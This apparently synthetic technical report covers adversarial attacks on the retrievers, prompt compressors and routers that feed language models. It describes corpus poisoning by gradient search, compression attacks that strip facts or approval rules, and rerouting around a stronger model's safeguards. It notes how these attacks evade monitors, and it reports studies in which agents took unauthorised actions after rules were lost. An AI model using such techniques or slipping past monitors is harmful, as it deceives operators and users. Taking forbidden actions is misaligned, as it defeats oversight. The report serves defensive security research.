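# Attacks on the retrievers, compressors and routers that sit in front of a language model

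## What happens to a prompt before the model reads it

In an application built on a large language model, a preprocessing component is a smaller learned model that selects, shortens, rewrites or routes input before the backend model receives it. Retrievers pick documents to put into the prompt, compressors shorten the prompt, and routers choose which of several language models will answer. The backend model, which produces the answer or takes the action, normally gets safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and resist instructions from untrusted sources. Developers train preprocessing components for relevance, brevity or low cost, usually without safety training. Many also have low adversarial robustness, meaning that they fail on inputs designed to break them.

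This report covers learned components. It excludes fixed steps that applications also run on their input, such as resizing an image or cutting text off at a length limit, because these have no trained parameters.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps its staff buy equipment (the quantities here are invented). Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and commercial providers charge by the token. The developer has written a 400-token system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that open every prompt. An employee types a 20-token question asking which available laptop runs longest on one charge. The answer is somewhere in 50,000 product descriptions, which suppliers write and upload themselves.

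At 300 tokens each, the descriptions come to 15 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once. So the application first sends the question to a retriever, which returns the few descriptions most likely to help. Most retrievers of this kind use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. The application computes an embedding for every description in advance and one for the question when it arrives, then scores each description by its similarity to the question. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as arrows from the origin.

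Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and that of a passage on laptop batteries is (0.8, 0.6). Both arrows have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A passage on office chairs at (1, 0) scores 0.6. *Node Postprocessor Modules*, in the documentation for LlamaIndex, a popular framework for building such applications, shows a filter that drops every passage below a chosen score, 0.7 in its example. Of these two passages, that filter would keep only the one on batteries.

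Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, so that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones. This training rewards relevance but doesn't account for who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so an outsider can write passages that score well.

The assistant keeps the 20 best descriptions, which total 6,000 tokens, and passes them to a compressor, which shortens them to 3,000. According to Microsoft, whose researchers built the LLMLingua family of compressors, compression is useful because prompts can exceed tens of thousands of tokens, and long prompts slow responses, raise bills, overrun length limits and tend to make models miss material in the middle. Microsoft's blog article *LLMLingua* reports that in the developers' own tests on a set of school mathematics problems, answers arrived 1.7 to 5.7 times faster, with the largest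 speedup at tenfold compression.

### How a compressor picks tokens

The original LLMLingua deletes tokens that a reader could have guessed. It finds them with a small language model; the project page for Microsoft's *LLMLingua* names GPT2-small and LLaMA-7B as examples, both tiny or old by present standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and for a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N it is

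PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the small model gives the four words of "battery lasts nineteen hours" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/2, treating each word as one token, their product is 1/256. The fragment's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had faced four equally likely words each time. The individual words have perplexities of 4, 2, 16 and 2. A compressor that keeps the more surprising half keeps "battery" and "nineteen" and deletes the rest, and a capable backend model can still work out what the text meant.

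Misspelling the last word so that its probability drops to 1/512 raises the fragment's perplexity from 4 to 16. The misspelt word now ranks as the most surprising of the four, and since only two words can stay, the compressor drops "battery". Real compressors add further steps to this rule, but attackers exploit the fact that whether a token is kept depends on its neighbours.

The share of tokens that a compressor keeps is its retention rate. *LLMLingua-2*, a later version, replaces the perplexity rule with a small classifier that Microsoft trained on GPT-4's compressions to decide whether to keep or drop each token. Both versions use hard compression, which deletes tokens but still outputs text. *CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with soft compression, which replaces the prompt with a few learned vectors that the backend model reads instead of text. Developers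 usually train soft compressors to predict text or to reconstruct the original from the vectors. Both kinds of compressor aim to preserve the prompt's meaning in less space, and Liu and colleagues observe that compressors have had neither safety training nor training against adversarial edits.

### The router and the backend model

The prompt now holds 3,420 tokens, including the system prompt, the question and the shortened descriptions. A router takes this prompt and returns the name of a model. Developers add a router because strong models cost more and often run slower, and many questions do not need them.

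*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design for routing between two models. A learned scoring function S maps the prompt x to a number S(x) that estimates how hard the prompt is. If S(x) is below a threshold τ, the prompt goes to the cheap model, and otherwise to the strong one. The developer tunes τ on typical traffic so that, for example, at most a fifth of prompts reach the strong model. The scorer has to be cheap to run, or it would use up the savings, so routers tend to be far smaller than the models they choose between. Other designs wait for an answer before deciding. FrugalGPT, for instance, tries models in order of price and stops at the first answer that a learned judge scores as good enough.

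Not every application uses this order. Some route the question before retrieving anything, so the supplier's text never reaches the router. A router at the model's endpoint can receive the whole prompt. Microsoft says its commercial router analyses the system message, user message, tool definitions and conversation history together.

The backend model receives the prompt last, and it is the only part of this chain with rules about whom to obey. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* set out the order of authority in the company's specification of intended behaviour: root rules that no conversation can override, then system, developer and user instructions, then default guidelines. An October 2025 revision clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided this fits what the user wants. Training a model to follow such rules gives it some basis for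 ignoring a command buried in a product description, but helps less when an upstream component has already removed the facts the answer needed.

### Who writes which part

In the example, about 3,000 of the final prompt's 3,420 tokens come from suppliers, so an outsider can write most of it. Real agents mix more kinds of text, and whether a given part is open to tampering depends on the application.

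| Part of the prompt | Usual writer | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Yes |
| User request | User | Yes here; no if the user is the attacker |
| Retrieved passages, web pages, uploaded files | Often outsiders | No |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Only if the developer wrote or checked them |
| Conversation history | User, model and tools | Only in part |

Untrusted input means text or images that an outsider can write or alter. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only publish such material, such as documentation on a public tool platform, a PDF on social media or a web page. The compressor in their agent receives the whole prompt, including both trusted and untrusted text. LlamaIndex's *Longllmlingua*, a compressor for retrieved text, joins all the passages into one string before shortening them, so it compresses a supplier's text together with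 its competitors'.

Shafran and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the user is the adversary. A customer who pays a flat price per question benefits from getting every question sent to the expensive model, and a rival might do the same to run up the operator's bill. The label "trusted" in the table therefore depends on whom the attack would harm.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a learned model gives a wrong output. In the notation of Shafran and colleagues, an attacker targeting a router R looks for a small change Δ to the input x such that R(x + Δ) ≠ R(x). The change doesn't have to mean anything to a person, as long as it moves a score across a threshold or, for a retriever, moves a document up the ranking.

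How the attacker finds Δ depends on their access to the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's parameters and can calculate how each possible edit would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters, so they often prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, before trying it on the target. An attack prepared on one model transfers if it succeeds against another.

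Papers use "black-box" for very different amounts of access, so their results are hard to compare. Shafran and colleagues' attacker trains or obtains another router and never queries the target before the attack. Liu and colleagues treat the backend model as a black box but let the attacker observe its final responses. To choose which words to edit against a hard compressor, they compute perplexities with a surrogate such as GPT-2 or Llama-2. Small models with public parameters make this preparation easy. LlamaIndex's compressor loads a public copy of Llama-2-7b by default, so an attacker who expects a developer to have kept that default can download the same model.

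Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing both that goal and how often the same result occurs without an attack. If an attacker edits 100 sets of product descriptions and the assistant recommends the attacker's product in 82 of them, the ASR is 82%. If it would have recommended that product in 30 of them anyway, the attack gained only 52 recommendations. Liu and colleagues count a changed product recommendation as success in one task, while in another the attacker aims to remove relevant facts so that the model answers worse or not at all.

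### How widely developers use these components

Developers can add prompt compression with a few lines of code. LangChain's *LLMLingua Document Compressor* describes an integration that uses LLMLingua to shorten 20 documents fetched by a retriever. LlamaIndex offers a similar integration for LongLLMLingua. Microsoft's *LLMLingua Prompt Compression* describes a tool for Prompt Flow, the company's software for building language-model applications. The tool's default compression rate is 0.5.

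Liu and colleagues call compression "widely adopted" and list Cline, a coding agent, among LLMLingua's users, but they give no usage figures. Integration in a framework shows only that developers can turn compression on. Microsoft describes its LLMLingua project page as being for research demonstration.

Two of these three routes are also becoming outdated. Microsoft ended feature development of Prompt Flow on 20 April 2026 and will retire it a year later, according to its migration notice. According to a newer version of the notice, the container images no longer receive even security updates, which affects anyone still running a compressor in Prompt Flow. LangChain's *ContextualCompressionRetriever*, the wrapper that joins a retriever to a compressor, is now in `langchain_classic`, a package for older parts of the library.

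Even so, the technique has moved into newer software. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a compression library for agents, first released in September 2026. It shortens system prompts, conversation history and tool descriptions, and can use LLMLingua to compress text. The November version can also select tools with a 0.6-billion-parameter ranking model, which is about ten times faster than the default 35-billion-parameter model but saves fewer tokens. A program that once compressed only retrieved documents can thus use small models to select which tools the agent sees.

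The evidence of commercial use is firmer for routers. Some companies sell routing as a separate service. In early 2025, Shafran and colleagues listed Unify, Martian and NotDiamond and reported the vendors' claims of savings, up to 98% for Martian. Cloud platforms offer routers too. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes one that predicts how well each model would answer and chooses among models in a single family. AWS advertises costs up to 30% lower, though the page with that figure still lists Claude 3.5-generation models.

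In late 2026, Microsoft's *model-router* page listed its router as generally available with 43 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. According to Microsoft's overview, the router's default mode picks the cheapest of the models predicted to come within a small margin of the best, for example 1% to 2%. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its documents are inconsistent about whether the router counts as a language model. According to a May 2026 post by Microsoft (2026), the router bases its choice only on text and ignores any image a user attaches.

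OpenAI put the best-known router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since scaled it back. Within days of the launch, users were complaining about lost control and inconsistent answers, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. In December OpenAI stopped automatically sending free and Go users' harder questions to a reasoning model (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). By the spring of 2026 The Decoder found the automatic setting in a configuration menu. With GPT-6, users choose thinking levels by hand, and on Plus and Pro plans the fast setting no longer switches to a higher level for complex requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business and enterprise workspaces have their own rules. OpenAI still lets ChatGPT switch automatically for safety, so routing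 there is no longer only a way to save money.

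## How these attacks differ from attacks on the aligned model

Write f for the preprocessing component, M for the backend model, x for the context that the application has gathered and q for the user's question. The answer y is then

y = M(f(x), q).

Liu and colleagues use this form for compressors, and it fits other components with small changes. Some compressors also read the question, so f(x) becomes f(x, q). *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) calls this query-aware compression. A retriever also takes both x and q, where x is the whole document collection. A router passes the text on unchanged and chooses which model serves as M.

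Most research on attacking language models concerns the aligned model itself. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a crafted prompt that forces a model to generate content its safety policies forbid, and prompt injection as slipping instructions into a query to override the system's own instructions or safety mechanisms. Attackers can also hide such instructions in retrieved documents or tool outputs. *DICE* (2026) points out that both attacks test whether an input can override the constraints on a model's behaviour.

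A jailbreak or an injection works only if the language model M complies with the attacker's request or instruction. An attack on f, the retriever, compressor or router in front of M, only has to cause a wrong selection, deletion or routing decision. M can then behave exactly as trained and still produce the result the attacker wanted.

### What the attacker wants

The supplier who wants the purchasing assistant to recommend its laptop could use prompt injection and put a command to recommend it in the product description, which works only if M obeys it. If the supplier attacks the compressor instead, it edits the description so that more of the laptop's selling points survive compression. M then compares the laptops fairly on the facts it receives and picks the supplier's. Liu and colleagues call this promotion. They also test degradation, where the edits make the compressor delete the strong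 points of the product M would have preferred. For degradation, the attacker must be able to alter text about a rival's product.

A wrong answer after an attack doesn't prove that f failed, because the edit may have misled M directly. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026), which studies models that read images, defines an ideal attack as a small change to an image that leaves the model's answer correct on the full image but makes it wrong at every compression level in a given range. Requiring a correct answer on the full image excludes edits that mislead the model without compression. The attack used in the paper optimises a simpler substitute for this goal, so it may not always meet the definition. The same check works for text, by running M on the altered input with and without f and seeing whether the error appears only when f is present.

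Some attacks target both stages. The attacker in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) writes a document in two parts. One part serves only to make the retriever return the document, and the other contains the instructions that M is meant to follow. Safety training can help M resist those instructions, but only after the retriever has returned the document.

### What the attack text contains

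An injected instruction must survive whatever f does to the prompt in a form that M can still read. Text that attacks f may contain no instruction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface*, a revised account of their compression attack, that the altered text doesn't even have to survive compression. In the battery example, a misspelling could push a useful word out of the prompt, and a compressor with further steps might then delete the misspelling too.

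Shafran and colleagues found that telling a router to treat a question as complex did little, while short strings of meaningless tokens worked. A scoring model doesn't carry out the commands in the text it scores. A command's words affect the score only through patterns the model learned in training, and those patterns may be unrelated to the command's meaning.

This difference fades when f is itself a chat model that summarises or rewrites the prompt. Such a model follows instructions, so an attacker can inject a command aimed at it. According to *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), the usual injection adds a malicious instruction to what M reads, whereas the attack on a summariser removes a legitimate one.

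### Access and computation

Attacking f often requires little computing power and no access to M's parameters. Shafran and colleagues needed 6 to 31 minutes on average, depending on the router, to find a misleading prefix on one A40 data-centre graphics processor, and the same prefix worked on many questions. Liu and colleagues' white-box attack on soft compressors took 11 to 26 seconds on a single processor.

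*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack that uses at most ten queries against a fact-checking system with several components. It contrasts this with GCG, a jailbreak method that appends an optimised string to a request and takes thousands of optimisation steps. The two counts are not directly comparable, because queries go to a running system while optimisation steps run on the attacker's own machine. The paper also cites BEAST, which finds jailbreaking strings in under a minute, so low effort does not by itself distinguish attacks on f from attacks on the aligned model.

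The more consistent difference is which part of the system the attacker has to know. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* uses only the embedding model's public interface, which returns an embedding for any text sent to it. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, the attacker knows the image encoder's parameters but doesn't know the question, the language model, the compressor or the exact compression level. Knowing M still helps when the attacker wants a particular answer, because the attacker has to predict how M will react to the altered prompt. Liu and colleagues' later attack uses surrogates for both the compressor and the backend model.

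### What a monitor of the backend model can see

Many safety tools inspect what goes into M or what comes out. How much they can detect depends on which component the attacker targets.

| Component attacked | What reaches the backend model | What a monitor of its input could find |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The attacker's passage, usually whole | Odd wording, or an instruction if there is one |
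| Hard compressor | Shortened text, perhaps without the attacker's edits | Gaps, which also occur in normal use |
| Soft compressor | Learned vectors | No readable text to check |
| Router | The full prompt, including any added prefix | The prefix |

Gaps in a compressed prompt are weak evidence of tampering because hard compression leaves them in every prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* notes that a compressed prompt has to make sense only to the model that receives it, so a human reviewer can't treat broken grammar as a sign of tampering either. To see what the compressor removed, a monitor has to compare the compressed context with the original.

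The attack may be even harder to detect from the output. A filter can look for the forbidden content that a successful jailbreak produces, but a successful attack on f may produce an ordinary product recommendation. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, a model occasionally remarked that part of the question looked like a jumble of characters, then answered anyway, but most answers did not mention the prefix. Someone who reads only those answers would see nothing wrong, because the harm is a higher bill for the operator.

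### When two contexts become one

Suppose an agent orders office equipment, and a user asks it to order twelve monitors. Consider two possible contexts:

- Context A: "Monitors cost $90 each. Orders above $1,000 need a manager's approval."
- Context B: "Monitors cost $90 each."

The order comes to $1,080, so the agent should seek approval in A and can go ahead in B. Now suppose the compressor turns both into "Monitors $90 each". In symbols, f(A) = f(B), and therefore

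M(f(A), q) = M(f(B), q).

M receives the same input in both cases, so training cannot make it treat them differently. If M's output is partly random, the probability distribution over its outputs is the same in both cases.

Training can only change which mistake M makes. Suppose M places the order with probability a and otherwise asks for approval. In A it breaks the rule with probability a, and in B it asks needlessly with probability 1 − a, so the two error rates always add up to 1. If a share p of the cases that reach M came from contexts with the rule, the lowest overall error rate M can achieve is the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.3, M does best by always placing the order, and it is wrong 30% of the time. If breaking the rule is much worse than a delay, M should always ask, even though some requests will be needless.

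Any compressor that shortens text must give some inputs the same output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens but only Vᵐ of m tokens, so compressing from n to m leaves an average of Vⁿ⁻ᵐ inputs for each output. Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, and ordinary prose is repetitive, so a good compressor can shorten prose without much harm. An attacker tries to make the compressor merge contexts that require different actions. Liu and colleagues use the term "adversarial information loss" for the harm this causes beyond that of ordinary compression.

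Chen tested what happens when a rule disappears, using agents whose history a language model summarizes when it grows too long. This step, called compaction, corresponds to f. In one scenario, a company forbids email to outside addresses, the agent does a lot of unrelated work, and the user then asks it to email someone outside. Across nine scenarios and seven models, no agent broke the rule while the full history was visible, but agents broke it in 30% of runs after compaction.

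Chen also had a language model judge whether each summary had kept the rule, in runs with and without an attacker. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary omitted it. A separate test changed only whether the summary included the rule. With GLM-5.1, one of the models, omitting the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring it reduced this to zero.

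In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same tasks with a shortened history that either kept or omitted the operator's restrictions. Agents carried out unauthorised actions in none of the 100 runs that kept the restrictions and in 87% of the 100 that omitted them. Because the researchers removed the restrictions on purpose, the 87% measures the effect of missing restrictions, not how often compaction loses them.

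*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how often that happens in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of the users' 269 constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The approval limit in Context A resembles the instructions that summaries dropped more often.

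### What the backend model can still do

The argument applies in full only when f maps both contexts to exactly the same output and M has no other source of information. In practice, a compressed prompt may keep some trace of the missing rule. For instance, M might respond to a reference to "the usual approval" with a question about what that approval is. Liu and colleagues found that larger backend models were somewhat more resistant to their attacks.

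A model's general knowledge can also make up for some missing information. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as not destroying a live database. Models often refuse those actions without being told to, so losing the written rule matters less, but training can't teach them a particular company's approval limit.

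An agent with tools can also look things up again. Salle and colleagues found that two recent models kept nearly the same scores on long programming and research tasks no matter how early compaction began, and they attribute this to the agents' ability to re-read their own files. An agent can't recover a rule this way if the rule appeared only in the conversation. If the company in the example keeps its purchasing policy in a file and M opens that file before ordering, M's input is no longer limited to f(x) and q, and the two contexts become distinguishable again.

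When information may be missing, the safest response is to ask the user or refuse to act, but agents don't reliably do either. Chen told agents to reply with a single tool call, which left them little room to ask questions, so Chen's violation rates may overstate the risk for agents that are free to ask. Ying and colleagues always gave agents an authorised way to do the task and counted asking the operator for help as a safe outcome, yet most agents that weren't shown the restrictions still violated them.

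The attacker may also want M to refuse. In Liu and colleagues' question-answering task, an attack succeeds even if M gives no answer. In that case M has not made anything up, but the user still has no answer.

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure, though the results show that the agent also had an effect. Chen ran each pairing of three summarisers and three agents 15 times. When DeepSeek's model wrote the summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% with Claude as the agent to 93% with DeepSeek. When GLM wrote them, the rate was between 7% and 13% for every agent. The summariser determined how much of the rule remained in the summary, but the agents differed in how cautiously they acted without it.

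### Control plane integrity

Routing attacks don't fit this argument so neatly, since M may receive the whole prompt and answer it well. To describe what goes wrong, Shafran and colleagues borrow the term control plane from networking and apply it to any system that directs the use of one or more language models. For each input, such a system produces a record of calls

T = (i₁, z₁), (i₂, z₂), …, (i_m, z_m),

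where i_j identifies the model used for call j and z_j is the text sent to it. A router that chooses between two models makes just one call per question.

The designer's policy for these calls is a test that a series of records passes or fails. In Shafran and colleagues' example, the share of questions that go to the strong model can be at most ε. If ε is 0.2, a series of ten questions passes with two calls to the strong model and fails with three. Control plane integrity means that an adversary can't subvert decisions about which model to call with their inputs.

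Shafran and colleagues distinguish two versions of the attack. In the unconstrained version, the adversary may send any text, which is enough to run up someone's bill. In the harder version, called input adaptation, the adversary starts with real questions and must alter them without making the answers worse. This version suits a customer who pays a flat price per question. If an application charges 2 cents and the strong model costs 5, each rerouted question gives the customer 3 cents' worth of extra service.

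Ordinary evasion attacks use adversarial examples to make a classifier give the wrong output. Attacks on routers borrow these techniques but target the sequence of calls, and the final answer may be correct or even better than before. The policy also applies to the whole batch. No single question in a batch of ten breaks a 20% limit, so checking questions one at a time may not reveal the problem.

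Rerouting can also be a first step in an attack on M. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes an attacker who steers a question to a less secure model, avoiding the stronger model's safeguards. Shafran and colleagues suggest that when a system uses several specialised models to detect harmful content, an attacker might steer a text away from the model most likely to catch it. They leave testing this to later work.

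Shafran and colleagues concentrate on routers, but their definition covers more than routers. Since each record includes the text z_j as well as the choice of model, a policy could require every prompt for a purchase to contain the approval rule. The compressor that produced "Monitors $90 each" from Context A would violate this policy even if M happened to ask for approval. A developer could then test f without judging M's answers.

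### Does the lack of safety training explain the failures?

Liu and colleagues blame the weakness of compressors on the lack of both safety training and robustness training, which are different remedies. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a hard compressor's token scores and an embedding can't express a refusal, and a laptop description with odd spelling contains no harmful request.

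Developers can still train a component for security, even if it only selects tokens. *SecurityLingua* (2025), for example, presents a compressor meant to remove the distracting text in jailbreak prompts and so reveal their hidden intention. But learning to expose harmful requests is a different task from learning to keep a detail such as a laptop's battery life in the prompt after a supplier has tampered with the text.

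Chen's experiment is a more direct test, because the summarisers were chat models, including Claude, that often refuse dangerous actions on their own. Claude never broke a rule it could see, but when it wrote the summaries, the three agents then broke rules in 47% to 60% of runs, even without an attacker. Claude's training evidently did not ensure that its summaries retained the rules.

A fixed procedure with no learned parameters or safety training did better, with no violations, by always keeping the oldest part of the conversation. This worked because the test stated each rule at the beginning. The procedure could well lose a rule that a user added halfway through.

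Safety training doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness in M either. *DICE* cites work by Zou and colleagues on several models that had learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual form. Adding optimised strings to those requests bypassed the models' safety constraints.

Robustness is a separate property, defined without reference to harm. A component f is robust on an input x if f(x + Δ) remains acceptable for every change Δ that the attacker could make. "Acceptable" might mean that a router still chooses the same model, or that a compressor keeps the facts and rules needed for the task. Standard training on ordinary text rewards good average results and leaves rare, deliberately chosen inputs largely untested.

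Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect routers built from hand-written rules to be more robust than learned ones. They also found NotDiamond's commercial router harder to mislead than Unify's, although they report no safety training for either. Robustness alone doesn't make a component useful, since no input can mislead a router that sends every question to the strong model, but such a router saves no money.

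## Retrievers that choose which documents the model sees

An outsider can attack a retriever through corpus poisoning, which means adding passages to the collection it searches so that the retriever returns them. The attacker doesn't change the retriever's parameters or training data. Wikipedia, Reddit and catalogues written by suppliers all accept text from outsiders, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

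### Two encoders and a dot product

Most embedding-based retrievers are dual encoders. One neural network, the query encoder E_q, turns the question q into an embedding, and another, the passage encoder E_p, does the same for each passage p. Some designs use one network for both jobs. The retriever then scores each pair with a dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results:

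sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p).

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. E_p doesn't take the question as input, so the application can reuse the same passage embeddings for every search. Each search then takes only simple arithmetic.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's retriever returns two passages (k = 2), and the employee's question about battery life has the embedding (1, 2, 2). The collection holds three genuine passages, and only one of them, the battery test, contains the answer.

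| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop buying guide | (2, 1, 2) | 8 |
| Battery test | (−1, 2, 2) | 7 |
| Office chairs | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Attacker's passage, added later | (1, 2, 2) | 9 |

The battery test's score, for example, is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 7. Before the attack, the retriever returns the buying guide and the battery test. Afterwards, it returns the attacker's passage and the buying guide. The attacker has displaced the battery test without changing it, and the backend model never receives the answer.

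All the embeddings in the table have length 3, so ranking them by cosine would give the same order as ranking them by dot product. The two rankings can differ when a passage has an unusually long embedding. A passage at (6, 0, 3) would have a dot product of 12 and top the list, although its cosine with the question is only 0.60, against 0.78 for the battery test. An attacker can therefore raise a plain dot-product score either by pointing the passage's embedding towards the question's or by making it longer.

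### Searching for one passage that fits many questions

Attackers seldom know exactly what users will type. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, turned the problem into an optimisation over a sample of questions Q, in the hope that the result would also work on questions outside the sample. They look for the passage a with the highest average score:

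a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) × Σ E_q(q_i) · E_p(a′).

Earlier attacks targeted single questions or small sets of them. The average doesn't involve the other passages, so the attacker can prepare a passage without reading the collection.

A passage's average score across a set of questions equals its score against the average of the questions' embeddings. If two questions have embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2), a passage at (2, 1, 2) scores 8 and 10, an average of 9. The average of the two question embeddings is (2, 1, 2), and the passage also scores 9 against it. Later attacks use this shortcut to save a great deal of computation.

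Finding the best embedding is easy, but the attacker has to publish text, and the number of possible texts is enormous. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a 30-token passage has about 10¹³⁵ possible versions with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. Zhong and colleagues search this space with HotFlip, a method other researchers published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers.

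HotFlip starts from an ordinary passage and picks one token position at random. The retriever represents each token as an embedding, and the gradient g at that position measures how the score would respond to small changes in the embedding. Replacing a token whose embedding is e with one whose embedding is e′ changes the score by an estimated (e′ − e) · g. For example, if e is (1, 1) and g is (0.5, −1), a replacement at (3, 1) should raise the score by 2 × 0.5 = 1, while one at (1, 2) should lower it by 1. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

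The estimate is inexact because it treats a nonlinear score as linear. Su and colleagues found that the gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. The attacker therefore uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, runs the retriever on each and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Zhong and colleagues repeated this for 5,000 steps to produce each 50-token passage. The passages read as strings of unrelated words.

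A single passage works badly when the questions cover different subjects. If one question is embedded at (3, 0, 0) and another at (0, 3, 0), a passage of length 3 pointing midway between them scores about 6.4 on each, while a passage written for either question alone would score 9 on that question. Zhong and colleagues therefore group nearby questions with the k-means algorithm and optimise one passage for each group.

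### The first results and a rerun

Zhong and colleagues tested five retrievers on two public datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real questions with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO does the same with 8.8 million passages from the web. Two of the retrievers were versions of Contriever, one trained only on unlabelled text and the other trained further on MS MARCO. The other three, ANCE and two versions of DPR, were trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. The researchers counted a success when at least one of their passages appeared in the top 20 results for a question they hadn't used in the attack.

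Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code. The table gives success rates on NQ.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, rerun by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
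| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, NQ only | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues reached at least 50% on all five retrievers, including the supervised ones, ANCE and DPR. Li and colleagues stopped at 50 passages, so the original experiment is still the only evidence for the 500-passage result.

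Li and colleagues reproduced most of the pattern, but not every number. With one passage against the further-trained Contriever, they got 48.4%, compared with 0.5% in the original paper, and they suspect a misprint. The attack on the NQ-only version of DPR was weaker than in the original. They ran the original code only once for each 50-passage result because it took too long to repeat.

A top-20 success is modest, because the other 19 passages can all be genuine, and if one of them holds the answer, the backend model may still find it. But it does show that the attacker can place text in front of the model, which matters most when that text carries a message. In one test, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence of conspiracy-theory misinformation and optimised only the rest. Against Contriever on NQ, one such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions. With ten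 passages, the figure rose to 59.6%.

The passages also worked in collections they weren't made for. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages, prepared against Contriever with NQ questions, to other datasets. Contriever returned at least one of them for 94.1% of queries about finance, 97.2% of queries from the Quora forum, and 69.6% of queries in a collection of debate arguments.

### Making the attack cheaper

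With HotFlip in its original form, Li and colleagues needed about four hours on one L40 graphics processor for each passage, so 500 passages would take 2,000 processor-hours. They cut the time to 15 minutes per passage, or 125 processor-hours for 500, by replacing each batch of questions with its average embedding. Success rates stayed close to those of the original code and rose for ANCE and both versions of DPR.

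They also removed the need for sample questions by grouping the collection's own passages and aiming at the centre of each group. On two small collections, added passages equal to 0.01% of the total reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions with either version of Contriever. In the smaller collection, of 8,674 documents, that is a single passage. The same attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

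Su and colleagues changed how the search picks candidates. HotFlip might test 150 replacements at one random position, including many poor ones, and it can return to a position where it has already failed. Their method, approximate greedy gradient descent, tests the five most promising replacements at each of 30 positions. If none helps, it tests the next five at each position. In a test on Contriever, the candidates chosen this way included the best available one more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip.

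The better search helped most against ANCE, where one passage reached the top 20 for 80.9% of NQ questions, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. Both methods stayed near 2% against the DPR model trained only on NQ, barely above a search that picked its candidates at random. These rates are far higher than those of Zhong and colleagues partly because Su and colleagues tested on random samples of 10,000 passages, where an attacker's passage competes with far fewer others than in a collection of millions.

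Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, work on embeddings rather than swapping tokens one at a time. They first train a model to recover a document's text from the embeddings that the retriever computes for each of its tokens, which it does with about 99% accuracy for most of the retrievers they tested. A small network then alters those embeddings, and the recovery model turns the result back into text. The loss that trains the small network is

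L = L_MSE − min(L_CE, λ).

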